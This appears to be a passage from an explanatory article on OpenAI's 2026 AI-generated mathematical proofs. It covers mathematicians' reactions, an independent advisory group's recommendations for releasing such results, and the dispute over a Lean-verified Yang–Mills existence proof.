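In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved, but could not understand the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, said that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors.

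Editors have long judged unfamiliar authors partly by their prose. Someone who could write in the style of a field had usually spent years learning it, and a paper that misused basic terms was rarely worth a referee's time. Tao has pointed out that polished writing no longer signals competence, since a model can produce it for a wrong proof as easily as for a right one. The October manuscripts suggest that bad writing is also becoming a less reliable sign of bad mathematics, so an editor who rejects every unreadable paper might now reject a correct proof of an important theorem.

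Asking another model is not a reliable way to check a proof. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This was one model's opinion, and there was no known solution to compare the proof with, so the model could easily have rejected a correct proof.

A proof checked in Lean can show that a theorem is true even if nobody understands the proof, but mathematicians who want to use its methods in their own work get little from a proof they can't follow.

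### What the Advisory Group asked for

OpenAI had received advice on how to publish these results. Its September announcement of a Navier–Stokes proof had prompted an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement criticising the hurried announcement. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it.

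Some reports, including WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), credited OpenAI with setting up AGMAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replies that no one pays the members, that they hold their discussions without outsiders, and that they can say what they like in public as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The group has no power over what a company does and has not endorsed the October results.

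On 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its survey, the group published its recommendations. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For results they produce anyway, it distinguishes two cases. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands it yet, the company has additional duties. The table compares some of these duties with what OpenAI did a week later:

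| Recommendation | The October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | OpenAI did neither |
| Publish summarized reasoning, time taken and estimated cost for each result | Summaries for some results, with estimates of computing use |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | A total of about 4,000 attempts, but no list of the failures |
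| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible and state what remains | About 42% of the main results formalized |
| Cite related ideas and write in the style of an ordinary paper | Quality varied widely |

A week was a short time to meet these requests, but naming the model and publishing the prompts would have taken little work. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had noticed a similar omission in August, when OpenAI said each of its ten results had cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The failures matter because a grader that makes occasional mistakes will pass more wrong proofs when the model attempts more problems it can't solve.

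It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably generated them itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. A model-generated question may be new only because nobody thought it worth asking, so solving it is weaker evidence of progress than solving a problem people have worked on for years.

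AGMAI also proposes that companies fund the work of understanding their results, but that existing non-profit institutions decide who receives the money. This would make it harder for a company to direct attention to the results that suit its marketing.

Other proposals are aimed at mathematicians. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which 16 researchers drafted over eight months, calls on them to disclose how they used AI. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried to do this thoroughly in a paper that solved an open problem with GPT-5, labelling every paragraph as human or AI-written and linking to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder points out that this takes time and that human and AI writing can't always be clearly separated, since a person may choose or correct what a model writes. The labels could still help a referee decide which paragraphs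 to check most carefully.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) follows a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry at Harvard University on 22 and 23 October. It recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries it depends on. It also says universities must change what they reward as the value of different kinds of work changes. Checking and explaining a model's proofs would be an obvious candidate for more credit, since few people will spend months on it if hiring committees count only new theorems.

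### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more major results and, in a change of approach, asked outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", to organise groups to work on understanding them. It released the model's output on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, according to Hindustan Times, but held back a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics.

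That proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, whose equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* names David Gross as the committee's leader and Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov as its other members. They said they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

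AGMAI called for the proof's immediate release. The model had written the proof by 9 September and OpenAI had finished formalizing it on 16 October, according to OpenAI's statement as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department. Mathematicians had complained in October about receiving too many unchecked proofs and now complained about receiving none. These complaints are consistent because in both cases the company had announced results before others could reasonably assess them. A commenter on the blog compared the arrangement to a preprint server that posts a paper's title and abstract but withholds the paper.

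On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members had checked whether the formal statement matched the problem, a sensible precaution after the differences between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. They published the code, about a million lines, but not the written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand. The case for correctness therefore depended on Lean and on the committee's comparison of the formal statement with the problem.

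Critics soon disputed that comparison. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, on the same blog, quotes Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. The post argues that OpenAI's model proved only this weak kind of existence.

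One can try to construct such a theory by starting with approximations on a grid and making the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that some of these approximations approach a limit, but it may reveal little about what the limit is. As a much simpler example, the terms of the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, and so on all lie between −1 and 1, so compactness guarantees that some subsequence converges, but one subsequence converges to 1 and another to −1. Another commenter on the blog explains that for Yang–Mills theory, the limit might be a *free* theory, in which the particles don't interact. A free theory could satisfy the axioms without being the one that physicists use.

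Jaffe's place on the committee makes it unlikely that the members overlooked the exclusion, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but neither fact answers the objection. To settle it, someone has to compare the properties that the formal theorem establishes with those that the official description requires.

About a month after the announcement, the committee released the 1,147 pages, citing the controversy over its decision to keep them secret. By then other groups had used AI agents to derive written explanations from the published code, in some cases within hours. The release also covered further claims, including what OpenAI had called a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model, and calls the committee's assessments of this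 material highly incomplete. The blogger, who is hostile to the whole project, calls the manuscript "slop" but accepts that when Lean has verified a new and important theorem, the accompanying paper must contain something worthwhile.
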